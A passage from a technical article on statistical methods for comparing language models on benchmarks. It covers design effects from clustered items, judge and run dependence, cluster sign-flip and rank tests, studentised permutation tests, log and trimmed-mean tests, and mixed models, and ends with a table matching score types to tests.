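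Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the correlation of paired differences within subjects on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Across nine comparisons of neighbouring models in a top ten, the median correlation was 0.001 and the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for the models in fourth and fifth place, whose gap came mainly from particular subjects. Detecting their 6.6-point gap with 80% power would require 432 independent questions, but 13,621 clustered ones. After the correction for clustering, the benchmark was too small for six of the nine comparisons instead of four. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 14 clusters.

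Pairing sometimes removes the problem altogether. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies which people language models name in their answers. Its 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt, have a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so they are worth only 407 independent answers for comparisons between prompts. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts cancel in comparisons between models. According to the paper, applying the design effect to those comparisons would correct in the wrong direction. Pairing doesn't always remove the problem, as Kotawala's largest value shows, because two models may have different strengths in different clusters.

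#### Similar items are not necessarily dependent

When a benchmark has no labelled clusters, software can look for similar items. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) turned prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and grouped prompts whose embeddings were close together. On four sets of adversarial prompts, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They also found signs of clustering in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined.

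However, similar items can still be independent draws. If someone draws 1,000 questions independently from a pool in which a tenth concern chemistry, about 100 will be on chemistry, and their embeddings will lie close together. Items are dependent when the benchmark's makers choose a source, such as a passage or template, and write several items from it. Embeddings can help to find items that share a source, but the makers' records are better evidence.

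A benchmark's effective dimension is easy to mistake for its effective number of items. The effective dimension describes how tasks correlate across many agents, while the design effect depends on how the differences between two particular agents correlate within clusters. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculates the effective dimension from a table of which models pass which tasks, as (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the table's principal components. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 134 agents, it was 7.9. The 500 tasks can still give far more information about the gap between two agents than eight would. Even if all of them measured one ability, 500 independent tasks would give a much less noisy estimate of that gap than one task would.

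### Repeated runs, shared judges and leftover state

Evaluators often run a model several times on each item. If they count each run as a separate item, the data are clustered by item. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong, and the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12 and the variance between runs on the same item averages 1/6, so the correlation between those runs is 1/3. With ten runs per item, the design effect is 4.

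In a paired comparison of two such models whose chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between runs drops to 0.2 and the design effect to 2.8. A nominal 5% test that counts each run as a separate item would still reject a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time. The error disappears only if the two models have equal chances of success on every item, because the paired differences then contain only independent noise from the runs. Averaging the runs on each item before testing avoids the problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, instead resamples whole clusters, either of repeated answers or of questions about one passage.

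Repeated ratings by a model judge can be even more redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item on VerifyBench, a test of judges. The correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated judge, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

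#### One judge for the whole benchmark

A judge that prefers long answers, as in the earlier example, can favour one model on every item. The extra amount by which a judge raises A's score relative to B's varies between judges, but with a single judge it is the same for all n items. The whole benchmark is then one cluster, with a design effect of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of variance that comes from the choice of judge. If judges in general would rate the two models equally and ρ = 0.01, the false positive rate is about 16% on 100 items and 55% on 1,000. The analyst can't estimate ρ from the scores, because there is only one cluster.

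*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by having nine judges score answers from 42 systems. With a single judge, even unlimited items would not distinguish two systems unless they differed by at least 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which increased the disagreement among the judges. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared two answers side by side, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

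The usual standard errors can also leave out variance from judges, prompt wording and their interactions. The May 2026 version of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied several evaluations and found that this made the standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would raise the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test to between 24% and 43%. These figures don't measure variance from passages or templates. They also don't carry over directly to paired comparisons, because a judge's general leniency affects both models and cancels. With data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, the usual 95% intervals covered the target about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but just under 80% of the time with 2,000.

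#### State carried between tasks

An agent may leave files in a shared workspace, fill up a disk or keep notes from earlier tasks, so what it does on one task can affect its result on the next. Suppose the paired differences on tasks k places apart have correlation φᵏ. The design effect on a long benchmark is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). If φ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.5, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 11% of true null hypotheses.

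A cache can hide run-to-run variation by returning a stored answer instead of a new one. In Anand's experiment, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were initially exact copies from a cache, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent and the estimated noise between runs was zero.

### Items with different distributions

A mix of easy and hard items doesn't in itself violate the assumption of identical distributions. If every item is drawn independently from the same mixed pool, the paired differences are still i.i.d., and each follows the mixture of all the items' distributions.

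Fixed subject quotas violate the assumption that questions are independent and identically distributed. Suppose a benchmark always contains 500 mathematics and 500 history questions, and model A leads model B by 0.2 on average in mathematics and trails by 0.2 in history. Within each subject, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.5. The t-test uses the overall standard deviation, 0.54, which includes the difference between subjects even though the mix of subjects is fixed. Its standard error is therefore slightly too large, and it rejects the hypothesis that the models' average scores are equal about 3.5% of the time instead of 5% when that hypothesis is true.

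The same grouping can therefore increase or reduce the uncertainty. If a new edition of MMLU-Pro would contain the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are quotas, and the usual standard error is a little too large. If the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range, they are clusters, and Kotawala's correction applies. Kotawala also tried grouping the questions by difficulty, which left the benchmark too small for all nine comparisons. But any new edition would presumably contain both easy and hard questions, so treating difficulty levels as randomly chosen clusters is hard to justify.

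#### The efficiency floors survive unequal spreads

The signed-rank test can be valid without identical distributions. The efficiency floors also hold without them if all the differences shift by the same amount.

Suppose the difference on item i has density fᵢ and variance σᵢ², and is symmetric about zero when the models are equal. Assume also that the differences are independent and all shift by the same small amount θ. Let f̄ be the average of the n densities. Its variance, σ̄², is the average of the σᵢ².

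1. The Wilcoxon statistic W⁺ is the number of pairs with Dᵢ + Dⱼ > 0. The shift moves every such sum by 2θ. By symmetry, the density of Dᵢ + Dⱼ at zero is ∫fᵢfⱼ, so the probability of a positive sum rises by about 2θ∫fᵢfⱼ.
2. Averaged over all pairs, this is 2θ∫f̄². There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected value of W⁺ rises by n²θ∫f̄².
3. When the models are equal, the standard deviation of W⁺ is about √(n³/12) whatever the spreads, because only the signs are random. The standardised statistic therefore rises by θ√n × √12 ∫f̄².
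4. The t statistic rises by θ√n / σ̄.

The squared ratio of the two gains is

ARE (Wilcoxon relative to t) = 12σ̄² (∫f̄²)²

This is the formula for i.i.d. differences with f̄ in place of f. Since f̄ is a density with finite variance, Hodges and Lehmann's proof applies to it, and the ARE cannot fall below 0.864. The same substitution in Gastwirth and Wolff's proof shows that the ARE for normal scores is still at least 1. The argument holds only for a large sample in which no handful of items accounts for most of the variance.

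For example, if half the differences are normal with standard deviation 1 and half with standard deviation 3, the ARE is 1.48 for the Wilcoxon test and 1.26 for normal scores.

### Unequal gains and selected items

The averaged-density argument fails if A's gain varies from item to item. The t-test weights a gain equally on every item, but the Wilcoxon test weights the gain on item i by ∫fᵢf̄, which is largest for items whose differences lie close to zero. On the same half-and-half benchmark, the AREs relative to the t-test depend on which items A gains on.

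| Where A has an advantage | Normal scores | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all items | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Only on items with standard deviation 1 | 1.68 | 2.50 |
| Only on items with standard deviation 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

In the last row, both tests are below their floors. An improvement that helps only on difficult items with variable results could produce this pattern.

Gains differ between items in practice. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* found that model rankings vary substantially from one MMLU subject to another. This is compatible with Sha and Zhao's finding that MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an effective dimension of only 1.1, because that number describes a whole population of models, in which general ability accounts for most of the differences. Strengths in particular subjects matter more between two models of similar ability.

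Choosing questions by models' past performance can make equally accurate models score differently on a benchmark. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate on a large pool of questions, and A's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The benchmark's makers keep only questions that A got wrong on a single earlier attempt. A's average chance of success on these is 1/3. If B's chance rises on average by half as much as A's from one question to another, B's average is about 0.42. With fresh answers from both models on 500 such questions, B would be significantly better in a paired t-test more than 80% of the time, and about as often in a rank test, because B is better on the questions that remain.

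Selecting items based on other models' results needn't favour either of the models being compared. Anand kept the items on which systems' scores varied most, which makes differences between systems easier to detect. If a benchmark's makers judge each item separately against a fixed threshold, the selected items can still be independent draws, but from a narrower population. The gap between the two models' scores may be much larger on those items than on the original pool.

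### These items or new ones?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different calculations because different things vary in each.

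| Conclusion about | What varies |
|---|---|
| The scores from this run | nothing |
| The same items, run again | the models' answers |
| New items from the same sources | the items and the answers |
| New passages, templates or subjects | the clusters, the items and the answers |

Kotawala points out that the first row needs no hypothesis test, because the gap is a fixed number. For the second row, the standard error should include only the noise between runs. In the earlier example of two models with right-or-wrong answers, with ten runs per item, the standard error for the same items is about half the standard error for new items.

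Reporting the smaller standard error can make a leaderboard look more decisive than it is. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing reanalysed the results of 17 models. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but no pair remained separate after Messing included variation between tasks and between the software harnesses that run the agents.

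A signed-rank test can be exactly valid even on a fixed, hand-picked set of items, if the two models' scores are exchangeable on each item and the results on different items are independent. But exchangeability on every item is the strong null hypothesis, and rejecting it doesn't show which model has the higher average on new items.

An analyst who generalizes from a hand-picked benchmark to new items has to treat the benchmark's items as a random sample of what the same makers might have produced. That population can differ from the tasks users care about. For instance, makers may prefer questions with clear answers or code from popular repositories. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, whose results would be precise but incomplete. Clustered standard errors and rank tests don't account for items the makers never considered.

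## Which test should be used for which kind of score?

Some tests account for clusters, skewed differences or long tails. Each tests a different hypothesis and has a drawback, usually lower power or an extra assumption. No test can correct for items that a benchmark's makers never considered.

### Flipping the signs of whole clusters

For clustered items, the simplest remedy is a sign-flip test that treats each cluster as one unit.

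1. Add up the paired differences within each cluster.
2. Add up the cluster totals. This sum is the test statistic.
3. Flip the signs of the totals in all 2^q possible ways, where q is the number of clusters, and recalculate the sum each time.
4. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Suppose models A and B answer two questions on each of six passages.

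| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead on the two questions | −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 9, 10 | 11, 12 |
| Cluster total | −3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 |

The totals add up to 72. Only 4 of the 64 sign patterns give a sum that far from zero, so p = 4/64 = 0.0625. Flipping the signs of the 12 questions' scores separately would give 10/4,096, or 0.0024, but that test counts the two questions on each passage as independent evidence.

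The smallest possible p-value is 2/2^q, which occurs only if every cluster favours the same model.

| Clusters | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The test therefore needs at least six clusters to reject at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0033 and raises the minimum to ten clusters. The earlier example of five questions copied 20 times each has only five clusters, so this test would never reject.

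The test is exact if flipping the signs of all the differences in a cluster together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. According to *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), a weaker condition is enough when there are a few large clusters. The clusters must be independent and their averages approximately normal and centred on zero, but the averages may have different variances. This version assumes the models are equal within every cluster, not just overall.

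With many clusters, the test of the mean does not require symmetry, but no single cluster may hold a large share of the data. For the related problem of flipping the signs of regression residuals, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) requires the sum of the clusters' squared shares of the data to approach zero. If each subject is a cluster, this sum is about 0.07 for a benchmark with fourteen subjects of equal size and at least 0.25 for one with half its items in a single subject.

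An alternative is the t-test on the cluster averages that Ibragimov and Müller proposed in 2010, which has q − 1 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.025 for the six passages. Ritzwoller and colleagues report that at the 5% level its false positive rate is at most 5% with as few as two clusters, if the averages are approximately normal. Its false positive rate may be far below 5% when the clusters' variances differ a lot, and it was considerably less powerful than sign flips in simulations.

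### Signed-rank tests for clustered items

The cluster test also works with ranks. Jiang, He and colleagues (2017) describe two versions of the signed-rank test in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, and both are available in their R package.

Rosner, Glynn and Lee's version ranks the absolute differences of all items together and puts the signs back. It adds up the signed ranks within each cluster to get a total Sᵢ, then flips the signs of these totals. If all clusters have the same size, the large-sample statistic is

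z = ΣSᵢ / √(ΣSᵢ²)

In the six-passage example, the absolute differences run from 1 to 12 and equal their ranks, so the exact p-value is again 0.0625. The large-sample formula gives z = 72/√1,294 = 2.00 and p = 0.045, which is low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The exact test is safer with so few clusters.

For clusters of different sizes, this test averages the signed ranks in each cluster and gives more weight to the more precise averages. It assumes that the correlation within clusters is the same for every cluster and that a cluster's size is unrelated to the differences in it. The second assumption fails if, for example, long passages have more questions and model A is better at long passages.

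Datta and Satten's version allows for that.

1. Pick one difference at random from each cluster.
2. Compute the signed-rank statistic for the picked differences.
3. Average the statistic over all possible picks. A formula gives this average without enumerating them.
4. Divide by an estimated standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The test gives each cluster equal weight, however many items it contains. It therefore concerns a random question from a random passage, while a leaderboard average concerns a random question from the whole benchmark. The test also relies on having many clusters.

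The null hypothesis of both versions is still that the differences are symmetric about zero, so they correct for clustering but not for skewness.

### Permutation tests that allow for unequal distributions

When two models have answered different items, a permutation test repeatedly shuffles the labels A and B among all the scores and recalculates the difference in averages. The test is exact if both models' scores come from the same distribution. But *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) points out that it is not generally valid for testing whether the averages are equal, even in large samples.

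The problem is the variance. Suppose A answered m items and B answered n others. Ritzwoller and colleagues' formulas give these variances for the gap:

- in reality: Var(A)/m + Var(B)/n
- after shuffling: Var(A)/n + Var(B)/m

Shuffling scores between models A and B in effect swaps the two sample sizes in the formula for the variance of the difference in averages. This makes no difference if the sample sizes or the variances of the scores are equal. But suppose A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 on 100 items and B's have a standard deviation of 0.2 on 400 items. The true variance of the difference is 0.0017, but shuffling gives only 0.0008, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 18% of the time when the true averages are equal.

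The remedy is to studentise the gap by dividing it by its estimated standard error, √(s²_A/m + s²_B/n), with the gap and the standard error recalculated for every shuffle. The studentised gap has approximately the same distribution whatever the two variances are. The test is exact when the two score distributions are identical and approximately valid when only their averages are equal. Janssen published such a test in 1997, and Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, extended the method to medians and many other quantities.

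Ritzwoller and colleagues checked this on the log earnings of men and women, adjusted so that both populations had the same average. In samples of 100 people, the ordinary permutation test rejected too often, while the studentised one rejected at about the correct rate.

The same correction works for the rank-sum test. The studentised version keeps the original test's efficiency relative to the t-test. It is approximately valid for testing whether a random score from A beats one from B half the time, but it still doesn't test whether the average scores are equal.

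#### Paired scores need no extra step

A sign-flip test on raw paired differences already has both properties. Flipping signs leaves ΣDᵢ² unchanged, so the t statistic increases with the mean difference, and studentising wouldn't change the p-value.

Ritzwoller and colleagues explain why the test doesn't need symmetry in large samples. Random sign flips give the average a variance of ΣDᵢ²/n², which is close to its true variance when μ = 0 and the variance is finite. Studentising the signed-rank statistic would not make it a valid test of μ = 0, because studentising corrects the statistic's spread but not the shift in its centre caused by skewness.

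The approximation can be poor when losses are rare. In the earlier example, where A costs much more than B on 1% of tasks, the sign-flip test on 100 tasks fails in the same way as the t-test. A sample needs 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the expensive ones.

### Logarithms of speedups and costs

Taking logs of positive scores often removes a long tail caused by differences in task size. For example, if model B costs 1.5 times as much as model A on every task, the difference in log cost is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, whether the task is cheap or expensive.

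The analyst computes ln Aᵢ − ln Bᵢ for each task, runs a paired t-test on these differences, and exponentiates their average to get the ratio of A's geometric mean to B's. For example, if the average log difference on 100 tasks is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then t = 2.0 and A's geometric mean is 10.5% higher than B's, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 22%.

The null hypothesis is that the geometric means are equal, but two models with equal geometric means can have very different totals. Suppose both models' costs are lognormal with the same geometric mean, and the standard deviation of the log costs is 1 for model A and 1.5 for model B. The null hypothesis is then true, but B's average cost is e^0.625, or about 1.87, times A's.

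Failed runs are another difficulty, because a speedup of 0 has no logarithm. Replacing 0 with 0.01 gives a log of −4.6, and replacing it with 0.001 gives −6.9, so an arbitrary choice can create a new outlier. It is usually better to report failures separately, or to count a failed optimisation as a speedup of 1 if the user would keep the old program.

If one model's costs are higher than the other's by a constant factor, apart from symmetric noise, the differences in log cost follow a location shift. The Chernoff–Savage theorem then also applies, so in large samples the normal-scores test on these differences needs no more tasks than the t-test to reach the same power.

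### Trimmed means

To test whether the trimmed mean of the differences is zero:

1. Choose in advance what share to remove, commonly 20% at each end, and round the number of differences down to a whole number.
2. Average the h differences that remain.
3. In a copy of the data, replace each removed value with the nearest remaining one. Let Q be the sum of squared deviations of the copy from its own average.
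4. Divide the trimmed mean by √(Q/(h(h − 1))) and compare the result with Student's t distribution with h − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the earlier example with eight tasks, the differences were −0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40. Trimming removes −0.5 and 40 and leaves an average of 3.5. The copy is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, so Q = 30 and the standard error is √(30/30) = 1. The test statistic is therefore 3.5 with five degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.017. The ordinary t-test gave p = 0.15 and the signed-rank test gave p = 0.016.

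The 20% trimmed mean has an asymptotic relative efficiency of 0.87 compared with the ordinary mean on normal data, and 1.97 on Student t data with 3 degrees of freedom, so it needs about 14% more items in the first case and about half as many in the second. Its standard error doesn't rely on symmetry, unlike that of the usual signed-rank test.

When the differences are skewed, however, the trimmed mean differs from the ordinary mean. Trimming 20% at each end can hide severe failures on one task in seven, as it did in the earlier benchmark with 400 items. Trimming that much makes sense only if the analyst is willing to ignore such tasks.

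### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

An analyst who compares more than two models can fit all the scores at once. Mandujano Reyes uses a mixed-effects model in which

score = overall level + model + cluster + item within cluster + noise

The model effects are fixed numbers to estimate, while the cluster and item effects are random draws from normal distributions. An F-test checks whether all the models have equal averages. In a simulation with four equally good models, six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, but the F-test for items without clusters gave a false positive only 5.2% of the time. Pairwise comparisons after a significant F-test still need a correction.

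A mixed-effects model needs an item term. In the MMLU-Pro comparison described earlier, including only a subject term gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models, almost as large as without pairing. Adding the item term reduced it to 0.0130, close to the paired value.

But this statistical model doesn't correct a comparison for clusters that favour one AI model, because its cluster term is the same for A and B and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If some passages suit A and others suit B, the statistical model also needs a random effect for each combination of AI model and cluster. Estimating that effect well requires more than a handful of clusters.

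The normal distributions are only an approximation for right-or-wrong scores. Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a logistic mixed model or the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each item.

Llewellyn and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model that doesn't need labelled clusters. It groups prompts by their embeddings, treats the number of groups as unknown and gives every prompt in a group the same chance of success. The overall score is the average over groups. The model produces a probability distribution for that score rather than a p-value.

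This changes what is being estimated, because a group of 50 similar prompts counts as much as a single unusual one. On one set of adversarial prompts, a small model's estimated success rate fell from 0.31 to 0.26. The 95% interval narrowed from 0.22–0.40 to 0.24–0.28, although accounting for dependence usually widens an interval. One reason is that the Bayesian interval covers only the groups already in the benchmark.

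### What evaluation software and papers do

For paired scores, *evalci* offers a sign-flip test on the average difference, a bootstrap test and McNemar's test, each with a confidence interval for the average difference. It has no Wilcoxon test. The sign-flip test tries every pattern of signs for up to 12 items and a random sample of patterns for more. It flips the sign of each item's difference separately, so an analyst with clustered data should first combine the scores within each cluster.

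Random sampling limits how small a p-value can be. With 9,999 random patterns, the minimum is 1/10,000. In an example with nine models and 36 comparisons, *evalci* applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36. Five of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant, all with a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times the minimum. More comparisons would raise this corrected minimum, so they require more random patterns.

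*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents software for very large evaluations that includes the Wilcoxon test. It recommends McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores. For continuous scores, it recommends the paired t-test if the scores look normal and there are more than 30 items, and the Wilcoxon test at any sample size if they don't look normal. Its checks include the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality.

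Astrin and colleagues follow the same reasoning and add that their measures are bounded. Others use the Wilcoxon test without giving these reasons. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test to multiple-choice answers and the Wilcoxon test to a model judge's marks from 1 to 5.

#### Non-normal scores are not a reason to switch

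The t-test requires the average score to be approximately normal, but the individual scores don't have to be. Mitra also notes that large samples meet this requirement, yet the recommendation for non-normal scores makes no exception for large samples. Bounded scores support using the t-test because their variance is always finite.

Checking for normality first leads to a worse choice of test on large benchmarks. The Shapiro–Wilk test detects smaller departures from normality as the number of items grows. Differences between marks from 1 to 5 are always whole numbers, so with several hundred items the check will almost always reject normality. The software would then choose the Wilcoxon test at the sample sizes where the t-test is most reliable and skewness distorts the Wilcoxon test most.

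The switch also changes the hypothesis being tested. In the earlier example with 400 items, B had the higher average, but the Wilcoxon test favoured A. A report that printed B's higher average next to the Wilcoxon p-value would therefore appear to show a significant lead for B.

Better reasons to use a rank test are that the null hypothesis is exchangeability, that the score differences are plausibly symmetric with heavy tails, or that the typical item matters more than the total score.

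Clustering may be a bigger problem than non-normality in both papers. Astrin and colleagues' 3,097 Hebrew test replies come from only 200 conversations, about 15 each, and their tests, as described, treat the replies as independent. Their conclusion about support strategies would probably still hold after correcting for this. The largest Hebrew p-value for that measure, about 10⁻¹⁹, corresponds to a z of about 9, and a correlation of 0.1 between replies in the same conversation would reduce that z to about 6.

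Significant results are less reliable when the models' scores are closer. Most of the 1,801 sentences in the context-level test by R'baiti and colleagues come in groups of up to four that use the same expression. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3 between the paired differences, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time.

### A table of choices

The effect size should describe the same quantity as the test. With a t-test this is the average difference, and with a Wilcoxon test it is the pseudomedian. Mitra's software also reports Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. Cohen's d is useful when the scale has no natural meaning, but accuracy, dollars and seconds are easier to interpret in their own units.

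If the total matters and scores have no upper limit, no test can make up for rare losses missing from the sample. The analyst can run several hundred items or, if real users would also stop a runaway task, cap the cost of each run.

| Kind of score | Defensible test | Effect size to report | When a normal-scores or Wilcoxon test is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | McNemar's test, in its exact or mid-p version if the models disagree on few items | Difference in accuracy, with the number of items that each model alone got right | Never needed, since both reduce to the sign test |
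| Bounded, such as partial credit or marks from 1 to 5 | Paired t-test or sign flips on the raw differences | Average difference with its interval | To test whether a small change had any effect, or if the differences are plausibly symmetric |
| Long-tailed, and the total matters | Paired t-test or sign flips on the raw differences, with many items | Average difference, with the share of the total that comes from the few largest items | Only if the differences are plausibly symmetric |
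| Long-tailed, and the typical item matters | t-test on logs, trimmed-mean test or signed-rank test | Ratio of geometric means, trimmed mean or pseudomedian, to match the test | If the differences, or their logs, roughly follow a symmetric location shift: normal scores for light tails, Wilcoxon for heavier ones |
| Clustered, with any of the above | Sign flips of whole clusters, or a t-test on cluster averages if there are few | The same effect size, with a clustered interval and the number of clusters | Under the same conditions, but in a version for clustered data |
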